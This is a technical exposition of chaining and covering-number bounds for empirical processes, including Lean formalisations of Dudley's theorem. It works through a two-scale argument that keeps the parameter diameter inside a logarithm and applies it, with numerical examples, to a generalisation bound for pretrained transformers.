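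The proof runs the chaining argument on a rare event. Let Y₁, …, Yₘ be non-negative variables with ψ₂ norm at most 1, and let E be an event of probability q. Green shows that, conditional on E, the expected maximum is at most √(log(1 + m/q)). Conditioning therefore has the same effect on the bound as multiplying the number of variables by 1/q. Apply this at every level, with E the event that the supremum Z is at least t. The extra log(1/q) contributes Δ·√(log(1/q)) in total, because the link lengths form a geometric series. Since Z is at least t on E,

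t ≤ E[Z | E] ≤ C·(J + Δ·√(log(1 + 1/q))).

Solving for q gives the tail.

For the empirical process, distances carry an additional factor of order b₁/√n. Under the local covering condition, with probability at least 1 − ξ,

sup |X(θ) − X(θ′)| ≤ C·b₁Δ·√((p + log(1/ξ))/n),

where C again depends only on A. Duchi states the same bound for losses that are Lipschitz for every sample. To bound |X(θ)| itself, add |X(θ₀)|, which the tail bound for a single fixed parameter controls at order b₀·√(log(1/ξ)/n).

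Dividing t by Δ rather than by J makes the bound tighter. A simpler argument, which van Handel attributes to Gilles Pisier, bounds the Orlicz norm of the whole supremum by a multiple of J. Since J is of order Δ·√p, this argument gives p·log(1/ξ) where the theorem above has p + log(1/ξ). With p = 10,000 and ξ = 10⁻⁶, its bound is 3.7 times larger.

Van Handel also distinguishes such a tail bound from a concentration inequality. The tail bound limits how far the supremum can exceed J, which is an upper bound on its mean but may be much larger. A concentration inequality would limit deviations from the mean itself, but would need stronger assumptions than sub-Gaussian increments.

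### Formal proofs in Lean

Two groups have proved versions of Dudley's theorem in Lean 4, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof. The versions bound different quantities and make different assumptions.

Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, fix the samples z₁, …, zₙ and attach a random sign to each. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a class of functions is the average, over all 2ⁿ sign patterns, of the largest signed mean (1/n)·Σ ±f(zᵢ) in the class. Their theorem bounds it by

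4ε + (12/√n)·∫ √(log Cov(u)) du, with u running from ε to c/2.

The distance between two functions is the root mean square of their difference on the samples. The constant c is an upper bound on the root mean square of every function in the class, and ε is any positive number below c/2. The other main hypothesis is that the class is totally bounded, meaning that for every radius, finitely many balls of that radius cover it. The theorem needs no measurability conditions because the average over signs is a finite sum.

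Sonoda and colleagues use these conditions to go from Rademacher complexity to the supremum of |X(θ)|. A supremum over uncountably many parameters need not be a random variable, in which case its tail probability is undefined. They first prove the result for countable classes, then extend it to parameter spaces with a countable dense subset, assuming that the loss is bounded and continuous in θ for each sample. The population risk must also be continuous, which they derive from the uniform bound on the loss and a further topological condition on the parameter space. They could not find this combination of conditions in the standard texts. They also had to distinguish the supremum of |X(θ)| from the supremum of X(θ), because chaining naturally bounds the latter. Textbooks often skip this step by assuming a symmetric class.

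Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, formalise the theorem for general sub-Gaussian processes. If the increments have parameter σ times the distance, their bound on E sup X is 12√2·σ times Dudley's integral from 0 to D, where D is at least the diameter. Their hypotheses are:

- the index set is totally bounded;
- the process is zero at a base point, and each of its variables is measurable;
- the exponentials of its increments are integrable;
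- its sample paths are continuous;
- the entropy integral is finite.

Some of these hypotheses prevent false theorems. Lean assigns the value 0 to the integral of a non-integrable function, so without the integrability hypothesis, a process with very heavy tails would satisfy E exp(…) ≤ exp(…) because its left side would be 0. In the same library, the entropy of a set with no finite covering is also 0 by convention, so total boundedness has to be a separate hypothesis. As in the derivation above, continuity extends the bound from a countable dense set to the whole index set. The loss of a ReLU transformer is continuous in the weights because the output is.

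The step from finite nets to a countable set also took more care than textbooks suggest. Zhang and colleagues use Fatou's lemma, which applies to non-negative functions. The maximum over a net can be negative, so they subtract a random lower bound whose expectation cancels at the end. They link each net point to a parent, as in the derivation above, but their constant is about 17, three times the 4√2 found there. Their covering numbers allow centres outside the set while their nets must lie inside it, which introduces a factor of 2. They also extend the integral to the full diameter, with a separate term for the coarsest net.

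An AI agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5, wrote most of the formal proofs from human plans in about 500 hours of supervised work. Three of the statements it received were false. One needed a bound on the ratio of the covering numbers at ε and 2ε, which total boundedness does not provide. The agent kept reporting unfinished proofs and proposing larger rewrites until a person found counterexamples.

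*Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean* (2025) had also used chaining, to prove the Kolmogorov–Chentsov theorem, which gives conditions for a process to have continuous paths. Other projects can reuse its formalization of covering numbers. Both versions of Dudley's theorem bound an expectation, so neither includes the Orlicz tail bound that Bai and colleagues use.

### The cost of a large diameter

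Chaining from a single point removes log n, but makes the bound proportional to b₁Δ. The single-net bound contains b₁Δ only inside a logarithm. The two are easiest to compare when the loss is at most b₀ in size and b₁-Lipschitz for every sample, so that both apply. For a norm ball with large p and n = 10,000, their leading terms, in units of b₀·√(p/n), are:

| b₁Δ/b₀ | Single net | Chaining from one point |
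|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 36 |
| 100 | 4.3 | 356 |

Even with b₁Δ = b₀, chaining gives the smaller bound only with more than about 300,000 samples. If b₁Δ = 10b₀, no realistic number of samples would be enough.

The long links at the start of the chain can make the bound loose. Two losses of size at most b₀ differ by at most 2b₀, however far apart their parameters are. The increment condition allows a difference of b₁ρ at distance ρ, which is a weaker limit once ρ exceeds 2b₀/b₁. When b₁Δ = 100b₀, chaining treats the longest links as if the loss could change by 100b₀ along them, and these links contribute the most to the sum. A chain that starts from a sufficiently fine net instead of a single point has no such links.

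## Why the diameter enters only through a logarithm

To avoid the long links, Bai and colleagues chain only inside balls of radius about b₀/b₁ and use a union bound over the balls. This gives the proposition behind their generalisation bound for transformers. The proposition assumes the local covering condition, log Cov(ball, ε) ≤ p·log(2Ar/ε) for every ball of radius r in Θ and 0 < ε ≤ 2r. It also assumes that the loss at each fixed θ is sub-Gaussian with scale b₀ and that its increments are sub-Gaussian with scale b₁·ρ(θ, θ′).

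Then, with probability at least 1 − ξ over n independent samples,

sup|X(θ)| ≤ C·b₀·√([p·log(2Aκ) + log(1/ξ)] / n),  where κ = 1 + b₁Δ/b₀.

The constant C is universal, so it does not depend on the loss, the distribution of z or the parameter set. The loss can be unbounded, and no single Lipschitz constant has to hold for every sample.

The ratio b₀/b₁ is the distance over which the loss can change by as much as its own scale, and κ is one plus the diameter Δ measured in that unit. Doubling Δ adds at most p·log 2, or about 0.7p, to the bracket, however large Δ is.

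### The proof

The argument works at two scales, with a radius ε ≤ Δ that one chooses at the end.

1. Cover Θ with balls. All of Θ lies within Δ of any one of its points, so the covering condition provides a net θ₁, …, θₘ of radius ε with log m ≤ p·log(2AΔ/ε).
2. Bound X at the centres. The union bound for finite classes shows that, with probability at least 1 − ξ/2, every centre satisfies |X(θⱼ)| ≤ 2.4·b₀·√(log(4m/ξ)/n).
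3. Chain inside each ball. The ball around θⱼ has diameter at most 2ε. Use the tail bound from chaining with this diameter and a failure probability of ξ/(2m). Within the ball, |X(θ) − X(θⱼ)| is then at most C·b₁ε·√([p·(1 + log A) + log(2m/ξ)]/n). A union bound over the m balls makes this true in all of them at once, with probability at least 1 − ξ/2.
4. Add the two bounds. Every θ lies in one of the balls, so |X(θ)| ≤ |X(θⱼ)| + |X(θ) − X(θⱼ)| for some j. With probability at least 1 − ξ, therefore,

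sup|X(θ)| ≤ C·(b₀ + b₁ε)·√([p·log(2AΔ/ε) + log(1/ξ)] / n).

(The constant A is at least 1, because the covering condition at ε = 2r would otherwise give a negative entropy. So 1 + log A is at most 1.5 times log(2AΔ/ε), and C can absorb it.)

It remains to choose ε. A large radius makes the factor b₀ + b₁ε large, and a small one makes the logarithm large. Take ε = Δ/κ. Then

b₁ε = b₀·b₁Δ/(b₀ + b₁Δ) < b₀,

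so the factor in front is less than 2b₀, and Δ/ε = κ. This is the stated bound. Going below this radius would gain at most a factor of 2 in front, while every halving of ε adds another 0.7p to the bracket.

The printed proof contains two slips that do not affect the result. The reversed inequality in the printed chaining theorem recurs inside the proof, but the next line uses the bound in the correct direction. The proof also counts the balls as if every set of diameter Δ fitted into a ball of radius Δ/2, which is true of a norm ball but not of an equilateral triangle. Correcting this replaces 2A with 4A inside the logarithm, which at most doubles the term.

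### Counting the balls

The diameter Δ enters only through m, the number of balls. Chaining inside one ball adds p·(1 + log A) to the bracket. This term does not depend on Δ, because the ball has radius about b₀/b₁ whatever the size of Θ. The union bound over the balls adds log m, which is at most p·log(2Aκ). With p = 10, A = 2 and κ = 10⁶, up to 10⁶⁶ balls may be needed, so the union bound adds at most 152, while chaining adds 17.

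We can therefore think of Θ as a finite class of (2Aκ)ᵖ models. Chaining uses the fact that two parameters in the same ball have related losses. The argument uses no relation between parameters in different balls, just as the union bound for a finite class uses no relation between its models.

The same bound also follows from a single chain, if one changes the distance. Let

d(θ, θ′) = min(b₁·ρ(θ, θ′), 2b₀).

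This is still a distance. The difference of two losses is sub-Gaussian with scale at most d, because the triangle inequality for the ψ₂ norm gives the limit 2b₀. In this distance Θ has diameter at most 2b₀, so Dudley's integral stops there. If b₁Δ ≥ b₀, the integral is at most

∫ √(p·log(2A·b₁Δ/u)) du ≤ 2b₀·√(p·(1 + log(A·b₁Δ/b₀))), with u running from 0 to 2b₀.

Dividing by √n gives a bound of the order stated in the proposition. The long links that made the plain chaining bound so large are absent, and Δ appears only in the covering number. Sriperumbudur and Szabó (2015) use this method for averages of cosines in *Optimal Rates for Random Fourier Features*. Their integral stops at 2 because two cosines never differ by more than 2.

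The proposition is loose when b₁Δ is much smaller than b₀. The losses in the class are then nearly equal, but κ is close to 1 and the bracket still contains p·log(2A). Chaining from one point gives a bound of order b₀·√(log(1/ξ)/n) + b₁Δ·√((p + log(1/ξ))/n), where p appears only in the term with the factor b₁Δ.

### Three bounds compared

Set every constant to 1, leave out log(1/ξ), and take p = 10, n = 10,000, b₀ = 1 and A = 2. The three methods then give

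- chaining from one point: b₁Δ·√(p/n);
- a single net: b₀·√(p·log(1 + b₁Δ√n/b₀)/n);
- two scales: b₀·√(p·log(2Aκ)/n).

| b₁Δ | Chaining from one point | Single net | Two scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.038 |
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.068 | 0.046 |
| 10³ | 32 | 0.107 | 0.091 |
| 10⁶ | 32,000 | 0.136 | 0.123 |
| 10¹² | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ | 0.180 | 0.170 |

At b₁Δ = 10⁶, chaining alone gives an error bound of 32,000 for a loss whose typical size is 1. The other two bounds are both informative and close to each other, and they stay close with the real constants restored. For a loss of size at most b₀ that is b₁-Lipschitz for every sample, with Θ a norm ball and the best radius chosen for each method, the single net gives 0.204 and the two-scale argument gives 0.196, a gain of only 4 per cent.

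So for bounded Lipschitz losses and ordinary sample sizes, the two-scale argument hardly improves the numerical bound, though it removes the ½·log n, as plain chaining does. Its greater advantage is that it needs only sub-Gaussian increments, so it also covers the linear loss with Gaussian z.

The logarithm also makes a crude value of b₁ good enough. Overestimating b₁ by a factor of 1,000 at b₁Δ = 10⁶ raises the bound only from 0.123 to 0.149. Overestimating b₀ by the same factor would make the bound several hundred times larger, because b₀ also appears outside the square root. Bai and colleagues use this insensitivity to b₁ when they measure the size of a transformer's weights with a norm that combines maxima and sums of operator norms over heads and layers. They remark that the choice of norm is inessential because their results depend on it only logarithmically. Even a b₁ that grows exponentially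 with the network's depth is acceptable, as the next section shows.

With the constant set to 1, the bound becomes useless when log(2Aκ) = n/p, where it reaches b₀. For the values in the table, this happens at κ of about 10⁴³³. In general, the bound tends to zero as long as log κ is small compared with n/p, so the diameter can grow almost exponentially with the number of samples.

### A loss that needs the logarithm

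Let z be a random number, and take the loss

ℓ(t; z) = cos(tz), for |t| ≤ T.

There is one parameter, so p = 1, and the diameter is 2T. The loss is at most 1 in absolute value. Since |cos(tz) − cos(t′z)| ≤ |z|·|t − t′|, the increment condition holds with b₁ equal to the sub-Gaussian scale of z. For large T, the proposition therefore gives a bound of order √(log T/n).

The process X(t) is well known in statistics. The characteristic function of z, φ(t) = E exp(itz), determines the distribution of z, and the empirical characteristic function replaces the expectation with the average over n samples. X(t) is the real part of the difference between them, and the imaginary part can be treated in the same way, with sines in place of cosines.

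Suppose z is a standard Gaussian, so that φ(t) = exp(−t²/2). At a single large t, X(t) has standard deviation 1/√(2n), which is 0.007 for n = 10,000. For large t and t′, X(t) and X(t′) have a correlation of about φ(t − t′), which is below 4 × 10⁻⁶ if the points are at least 5 apart. The interval from 0 to T = 10⁶ has room for 200,000 such points. The largest |X(t)| among 200,000 nearly independent Gaussian values is about √(log(200,000)/n), or 0.035, which is five times the standard deviation at a single point. The supremum over the whole interval is at least this large, so it does grow like √(log T/n), and the union bound over well-separated parameters loses only a constant factor.

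The same estimate works in p dimensions for the loss cos(⟨t, z⟩), where z is a standard Gaussian vector. A cube of side T contains about (T/5)ᵖ points at least 5 apart, so the supremum is of order √(p·log T/n) as long as p·log T is small compared with n. The product p·log κ in the proposition is therefore of the right order for this loss.

We can also show, without a Gaussian approximation, that every possible sample gives a large error at some t ≤ T once T reaches a constant multiple of 8ⁿ. Suppose z has a density. Then φ(t) tends to zero as t grows, so we can choose t₀ such that |φ(t)| ≤ 0.01 for all t ≥ t₀. By Dirichlet's approximation theorem, for any n real numbers there is a whole number k between 1 and 8ⁿ such that k times each of them lies within 1/8 of a whole number. We apply the theorem to the numbers t₀zᵢ/(2π) and set t = kt₀, which lies between t₀ and 8ⁿt₀. Every product tzᵢ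 is then within π/4 of a multiple of 2π, so every cosine is at least 0.70, and so is their average. The true expectation is at most 0.01, so the empirical average is wrong by at least 0.69 at this t.

No bound of the form √(g(T)/n), where g grows more slowly than log T, can hold under the assumptions of the proposition. At T = 8ⁿ·t₀, log T grows linearly with n, so such a bound would tend to zero as n increases, but the error there is always at least 0.69.

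In 1983, Sándor Csörgő and Vilmos Totik settled how fast T can grow with n. According to Lebedeva and Ushakov's *Uniformly Consistent Estimators of the Characteristic Function* (2007), they proved that the largest error over |t| ≤ Tₙ tends to zero almost surely if (log Tₙ)/n tends to zero, with no assumption about the tails of z. When z has a density and (log Tₙ)/n does not tend to zero, the error does not tend to zero either. The proposition gives the same condition for p = 1, that log κ must be small compared with n.

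Lebedeva and Ushakov find the same limit for an estimator that works on the whole real line. They multiply the empirical characteristic function by ϕ(ht), where ϕ is the characteristic function of a fixed distribution with a density, and h is a small positive number that depends on n. This factor suppresses the estimate where |t| is much larger than 1/h. If z has a density, the new estimator converges uniformly on the whole line exactly when h and log(1/h)/n both tend to zero. The cut-off 1/h can therefore grow with n at any rate slower than exponential.

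For some distributions the logarithm is unnecessary. Let z be 0 or 1 with equal probability. The loss is then 1 or cos t, and X(t) is (cos t − 1) times the error in the observed frequency of ones. Since |X(t)| is at most twice that error for every t, the supremum over the whole line is of order 1/√n. Andrey Feuerverger and Roman Mureika proved in 1977 that the empirical characteristic function converges uniformly on the whole line for every discrete distribution. The proposition still gives √(log T/n) for the coin flip, because b₀, b₁ and Δ are the same as for a Gaussian. A theorem that uses only these three quantities needs the logarithm, even though a particular loss may not.

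### Random Fourier features

Machine learning uses the same average of cosines to speed up kernel methods, which make predictions by comparing each new input with the training inputs. The comparison uses a kernel k(x, y), a measure of similarity. If k depends only on x − y and k(x, x) = 1, Bochner's theorem shows that

k(x, y) = E cos(⟨ω, x − y⟩)

for some random frequency vector ω. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht proposed in 2007 to replace the expectation with an average over n randomly drawn frequencies. Here ω plays the part of the sample z, and x − y that of the parameter. The approximation error over a set S of inputs is a supremum of |X|, and the diameter |S| determines the diameter of the parameter set.

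Sriperumbudur and Szabó prove that for inputs in d dimensions, the largest error is at most of order √([d·log|S| + log(1/ξ)]/n) for large |S|. They assume only that the squared length of ω has a finite expectation σ², which is weaker than the sub-Gaussian condition. They note, citing Csörgő and Totik, that the logarithmic dependence on |S| is the best possible.

They also contrast their result with Rahimi and Recht's, which they describe as growing linearly, like |S|·√(log n/n). This comparison is misleading. In their own restatement, the older result bounds the probability of an error above ε by a constant times

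(|S|σ/ε)^(2d/(d+2))·exp(−nε²/(4(d + 2))).

Setting this equal to a fixed failure probability and solving for ε gives a value of order √(d·log(|S|σ√n)/n), which already depends on |S| only through a logarithm. The older bound therefore also allows |S| to grow almost exponentially with n. The linear growth comes from choosing a much larger ε, for which the failure probability is a power of 1/n with an exponent of order |S|². The newer argument removes only the ½·log n term, as expected when chaining replaces a single net.

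The newer theorem has much worse explicit constants than the older inequality. For d = 10, σ = 1, |S| = 10⁶, n = 10,000 and ξ = 0.01, the older inequality gives an error of about 0.4, while the newer theorem gives 6.9, which is useless because the error can never exceed 2. The newer bound lacks the ½·log n term, but its leading term has a factor of 32, and no realistic number of features would make the saving large enough to compensate.

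### Losses with heavier tails

The squared error of a regression with Gaussian noise satisfies only a weaker condition. A random variable Y is sub-exponential with scale K if

E exp(|Y|/K) ≤ 2.

Its tail decays at least as fast as 2·exp(−t/K). The square of a standard Gaussian satisfies the condition with K = 8/3. More generally, the product of two sub-Gaussian variables is sub-exponential, and its scale is at most the product of theirs. This is convenient for the increments of a squared error, because the difference between two squared errors factorises. For predictions f and f′ of a label y,

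(y − f)² − (y − f′)² = (f′ − f)·(2y − f − f′).

If f′ − f is sub-Gaussian with a scale proportional to the distance between the parameters, and the other factor is also sub-Gaussian, then the increment condition holds in its sub-exponential form.

Bai and colleagues prove a second version of the proposition, with "sub-exponential" in place of "sub-Gaussian" in both assumptions on the loss. Write q = p·log(2Aκ) + log(1/ξ) for the bracket. Then, with probability at least 1 − ξ,

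sup|X(θ)| ≤ C·b₀·(√(q/n) + q/n).

The extra term comes from Bernstein's inequality. For an average of n independent sub-exponential variables with mean zero and scale K, it gives the tail

2·exp(−c·n·min(t²/K², t/K)).

Small deviations have a Gaussian tail and large ones an exponential tail. Setting the exponent equal to q and solving for the deviation t gives K·√(q/n) in the Gaussian range and K·q/n in the exponential range, up to constants.

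The only change the two-scale proof needs is to replace the function exp(x²) − 1 in the chaining theorem with exp(nx²/(1 + x)) − 1, whose inverse at y is of order √(log(1 + y)/n) + log(1 + y)/n. The entropy integral then has two terms, one with the square root of the metric entropy and one with the metric entropy itself. Both are finite in p dimensions because log(1/u) is integrable near zero.

When n ≥ q, the extra term is no larger than the first, so it at most doubles the bound. In the example with b₁Δ = 10⁶, q is 152 without the log(1/ξ) term, and the extra term adds 0.015 to the first term's 0.123. When n < q, the first term alone exceeds b₀, so the bound is of little use even without the extra term. Heavier tails therefore change almost nothing about how the bound depends on n. They matter more through b₀, which for an unclipped squared error grows with the square of the largest typical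 prediction error.

### Earlier and later versions

Two of the same researchers, Yu Bai and Song Mei, had already studied uniform convergence for smooth non-convex losses. *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses* (Mei, Bai and Montanari, 2016) shows that the gradient and Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the empirical risk are uniformly close to their population counterparts once the number of samples exceeds the number of parameters, up to logarithmic factors.

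If the empirical and population risks are close, this limits how bad an empirical minimiser can be, but does not help an algorithm find one. If their gradients and Hessians are also close, the empirical risk has the same arrangement of minima and saddle points as the population risk, provided that these points are well separated. Mei and colleagues use this to describe the stationary points completely and analyse the convergence of descent algorithms in several problems, including non-convex binary classification, robust regression and a Gaussian mixture model.

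Covering arguments extend to gradients because the length of a vector v is the largest value of ⟨u, v⟩ over unit vectors u. A net of radius ½ on the unit sphere can be chosen with at most 5ᵖ points, and the largest value of ⟨u, v⟩ over the net is at least half the length of v. Controlling all directions therefore adds only about 1.6p to the logarithm of the number of points.

Ahmed and Yang (2026), in *In-Context Estimation and Prediction for Parametric ODEs*, restate the sub-Gaussian proposition as their Lemma 5, for use with transformers that estimate the parameters of differential equations. They take a subset of p-dimensional Euclidean space with diameter D, and write the bound as

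C·B₀·√([p·log(2 + 2B₁D/B₀) + log(1/δ)] / n).

Their B₀, B₁ and δ correspond to b₀, b₁ and ξ, so the logarithm is log(2κ). The constant A does not appear because it equals 2 in Euclidean space and log(4κ) is at most twice log(2κ). They define the sub-Gaussian scale through exponential moments of centred variables, which changes it only by a constant factor. For the Hessian, Ahmed and Yang use a bound of order √(p·log n/n), whose constant includes the logarithm of the diameter.

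They give no separate proof of Lemma 5 and describe it as the standard chaining bound, citing Theorem 5.36 in Wainwright's textbook. But with the distance B₁·‖θ − θ′‖, that theorem gives a bound proportional to B₁D. To get the logarithm, one must either apply the theorem with the truncated distance min(B₁·‖θ − θ′‖, 2B₀) or add the union bound over small balls.

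## Applying the bound to a transformer

To apply the bound to a transformer, we need values for b₀ and b₁ and a norm on the weights. The scale b₀ is easy to find because clipping keeps the loss bounded. The rate b₁ is harder to find because a change in the first layer passes through every later layer before it affects the prediction. Bai and colleagues bound this effect one layer at a time and multiply the bounds.

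### The weights and the loss

The network has L layers with M heads each. Tokens are vectors of dimension D, and the feed-forward part has a hidden layer of width D′. Each head has three D × D matrices, and the feed-forward part has two matrices with DD′ entries each, so the number of parameters is

p = L·(3MD² + 2DD′).

Write ‖A‖ for the operator norm of a matrix, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The norm of one layer is

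max over heads of (‖Q‖, ‖K‖) + Σ over heads of ‖V‖ + ‖W₁‖ + ‖W₂‖,

and the norm of θ is that of its largest layer. The parameter set Θ contains every θ with norm at most B. It is a norm ball, so the local covering condition holds with A = 2, and its diameter is Δ = 2B.

The network clips in two places. At the input and after every layer, it shortens any token longer than R to length R. It also clips its prediction ŷ to the range of the labels, from −B_y to B_y, which limits the loss to 2B_y² as before. Bai and colleagues take b₀ = 4B_y². (A scale of 2.4·B_y² would be enough.)

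The slope of the loss as a function of ŷ is at most 2B_y. The prediction is one coordinate of the query's output token, and clipping it cannot increase the difference between two predictions. So if moving from θ to θ′ changes each output token by at most Λ·‖θ − θ′‖, the loss changes by at most 2B_yΛ·‖θ − θ′‖. This gives b₁ = 2B_yΛ up to a constant factor, and it remains to find Λ.

### The Lipschitz constants of one layer

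Measure the distance between two sequences by the token that differs most. Each part of a layer has two Lipschitz constants, one for changes in its weights and one for changes in its input. For tokens of length at most R and weights of norm at most B, Bai and colleagues obtain:

| Part of the layer | Change in the weights | Change in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | BR | 1 + B² |
| Attention | B²R³ | 1 + B³R² |

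For the weights, it is enough to bound the rate of change at every point of Θ. The straight line between any two points of Θ stays inside Θ, so this also bounds the total change between them.

The feed-forward part maps h to h + W₂·ReLU(W₁h). Adding a matrix E to W₂ changes the output by at most ‖E‖·‖W₁h‖, which is at most BR·‖E‖. Adding E to W₁ instead has the same bound, because ReLU never increases distances. If h moves a distance δ, the first term moves by δ and the second by at most ‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖·δ ≤ B²δ.

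An attention head adds to token i the average over j of ReLU(⟨Qhᵢ, Khⱼ⟩)·Vhⱼ. The score is at most ‖Q‖·‖K‖·R², and the vector Vhⱼ has length at most ‖V‖·R. Adding E to V therefore changes the head's output by at most B²R³·‖E‖. Adding E to Q changes it by at most ‖K‖·‖V‖·R³·‖E‖, and similarly for K. Across all heads, the largest ‖Q‖ or ‖K‖ plus the sum of the ‖V‖ is at most B, so the product of these two terms is at most B²/4. The changes in Q and K therefore contribute at most ½B²R³ times the largest of these changes. Including the changes in V gives an overall factor of B²R³.

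The input tokens appear three times in each term, once each with Q, K and V, so moving every token by δ changes the head's output by at most 3·‖Q‖·‖K‖·‖V‖·R²δ. Under the same constraint, the sum of these bounds over heads is at most (4/9)·B³R²δ. The table rounds 4/9 up to 1.

A full layer applies attention, then the feed-forward part, then clipping. Clipping a token to length R cannot increase distances either, because it moves each vector to the nearest point of a ball. The constants for the whole layer are

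- in the input: B_H = (1 + B²)·(1 + B³R²);
- in the weights: B_Θ = BR·(1 + BR² + B³R²).

The second is larger than the table alone suggests because the network does not clip between the two parts. Attention can lengthen a token from R to R + B³R³ before the feed-forward part acts on it. (The printed definition of B_H has B²R³ instead of B³R², but the proof gives the version here.)

### The product over depth

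To get from θ to θ′, replace the layers one at a time, starting with the first. When we replace layer ℓ, the layers below it are already the same in both networks, so layer ℓ receives the same input. Its output changes by at most B_Θ·‖θ − θ′‖, and each of the L − ℓ layers above it can magnify the change by B_H. Adding up the L replacements gives

Λ = L·B_H^(L−1)·B_Θ.

This bound on sensitivity grows exponentially with depth, and for some weights the true sensitivity does too. For example, take L = 12 layers and B = 10. In the input format of Bai and colleagues, every token has a coordinate that is always 1, and the query has a 0 in the coordinate for its missing label. Let the first layer add 5w to that label coordinate, where w is a single weight, and let each of the other 11 layers multiply it by 26. Feed-forward matrices of norm 5 can do this, because u + 5·5·u = 26u for positive u. The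 output is then 5·26¹¹·w, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁶·w, so increasing w from 0 to 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ moves the prediction from 0 to about 1.

Since b₁ appears only inside a logarithm, the exponential becomes a factor of L. With the values above, b₁Δ/b₀ = ΛB/B_y. Set m = 2 + max{B, R, 1/(2B_y)}. Multiplying out the definitions shows that B_H and B_Θ are both at most m⁷. The remaining factors are also at most powers of m, including L ≤ 2^(L−1) ≤ m^(L−1), and in total

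log(2Aκ) ≤ (8L + 5)·log m ≤ 13·L·log m.

Bai and colleagues use the looser constant 20. They also write the logarithm in their theorem as log(2 + max{B, R, B_y}), with B_y where the proof has 1/(2B_y). The two logarithms differ by more than a constant factor only when the labels are very small.

The general bound contains p·log(2Aκ), and depth now appears in both factors. It appears in p because every layer has its own weights, and in the logarithm because every layer can magnify a change made below it. Since the excess risk is at most 2·sup|X(θ)|, this gives the pretraining theorem of Bai and colleagues. If θ̂ minimises the empirical risk over Θ, then with probability at least 1 − ξ

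R(θ̂) ≤ inf R(θ) + O(B_y²·√([L²·(MD² + DD′)·log(2 + max{B, R, B_y}) + log(1/ξ)] / n)).

Here R(θ) is the population risk, and R alone is the clipping radius. Under this bound, doubling the network's depth requires four times as many sequences for the same guarantee, while doubling the number of heads requires at most about twice as many.

The second factor of L disappears if the layers are close to the identity. If B² and B³R² are both at most 1/L, then B_H^(L−1) is less than e² at any depth, and the logarithm grows only like log L. This regime is too restrictive for the transformers that Bai and colleagues construct, whose layers carry out steps of gradient descent. Their bound on the weight norm of that construction is larger than R.

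### Why the context length does not appear

The theorem's bound depends on n, the number of pretraining sequences, but not on N, the number of examples in each. One reason is that the same matrices act at every position, so a longer context adds no parameters. (The position markers in the input are fixed. Learned ones would add to p.) Another is that attention divides its sum over tokens by the number of tokens. Each term has the same upper bound, so their average does too. Finally, the distance is defined by the largest change over all tokens. Adding up the changes instead would make the distance grow with N.

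If attention summed without dividing, B³R² would become (N + 1)·B³R² in every layer. For N = 40 and 12 layers, this would add 12·log 41 ≈ 45 to log(2Aκ). Causal attention, in which a token can use only itself and earlier tokens, does not change the constants. In Bai and colleagues' version, token i averages over the first i tokens.

The bound does not contain the context length N, but this means only that a fixed network does not become harder to pretrain as its context gets longer. A network may need more layers or heads to make good use of a longer context, and the numbers of both appear in the bound.

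### What clipping is for

Without clipping between layers, the logarithm of the Lipschitz constant would grow exponentially with L. ReLU attention multiplies three token vectors together, so it can turn tokens of length R into tokens of length about B³R³, and the next layer can cube the length again. With B = R = 10 and 12 layers, the estimates above would allow tokens of length 10 to the power 1.9 million. The logarithm of the Lipschitz constant would be more than 4 million, compared with about 200 with clipping.

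The clipping radius R can be large because the bound depends on it only through log R. Bai and colleagues choose it large enough that clipping never changes the network's behaviour on the inputs they care about.

Clipping the prediction has a larger effect, because it determines b₀, which multiplies the whole bound. If the prediction could be as large as R = 10 while the labels stayed between −1 and 1, the loss could reach 60 instead of 2, and the bound would be about 30 times larger.

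### A 12-layer example

In their experiments, Bai and colleagues trained a network with L = 12, M = 8 and D = D′ = 64. On a single type of task, training usually took 300,000 steps with 64 new sequences each, or n = 19.2 million sequences in all. For illustration, take B = R = 10, B_y = 1 and C = 1. The calculation then goes as follows:

- parameters: p = 12·(3·8·64² + 2·64²) = 1,277,952;
- constants of one layer: B_H and B_Θ are both about 1.01 × 10⁷;
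- Lipschitz constant of the network: Λ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁸⁵;
- log-diameter: κ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁸⁶, so log(2Aκ) ≈ 200;
- bound on sup|X(θ)|: 4·√(200·p/n) ≈ 15.

The loss cannot exceed 2, so the bound is vacuous. The failure probability hardly matters, since log(1/ξ) is 4.6 for ξ = 0.01, while p·log(2Aκ) is 255 million. Changing B_y would not help, because the largest possible loss is proportional to B_y², and so is the bound, apart from a small change in its logarithm.

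Of the 200, the 12 layers contribute 16.1 each, or 194 in total. The same calculation for other depths, with everything else unchanged, gives:

| Layers L | Parameters p | log(2Aκ) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106,496 | 20 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 319,488 | 53 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 638,976 | 102 | 7.4 |
| 12 | 1,277,952 | 200 | 15 |
| 24 | 2,555,904 | 394 | 29 |

For 12 layers, the bound would fall to 2 at about a billion sequences, 53 times as many as the experiment used, and to 0.1 at about 400 billion. The bound grows slowly with the size of the weights. Multiplying both B and R by 10 raises it from 15 to 20.

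A sharper estimate of Λ could not reduce the bound below 6.6. The example with the factor 26¹¹ shows that Λ must be at least 1.8 × 10¹⁶ for this parameter set, so log(2Aκ) must be at least 41, which gives a bound of 6.6.

Chaining also improves the bound very little in this example. The extra ½·log n from one-step discretisation is about 8, which would raise the bound by 2 per cent. With the coarser net described earlier, the extra term ½·log(n/p) is only 1.4. The single net is the better choice for a numerical guarantee, because Hoeffding's inequality has explicit constants rather than an unknown C. For a loss between 0 and 2 and ξ = 0.01, the single net gives a bound of 5.2.

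A union bound over every 32-bit weight setting is tighter still, because the logarithm is then 22p instead of 200p. It gives 1.7, just below the largest possible loss. The covering bound is looser here because it has to allow for weights at which the network is extremely sensitive. Its balls therefore have a radius of about 10⁻⁸⁵, far smaller than the spacing of 32-bit numbers of ordinary size. For shallow or less sensitive models, the covering bound is tighter, as it was in the earlier example with 1,000 parameters.

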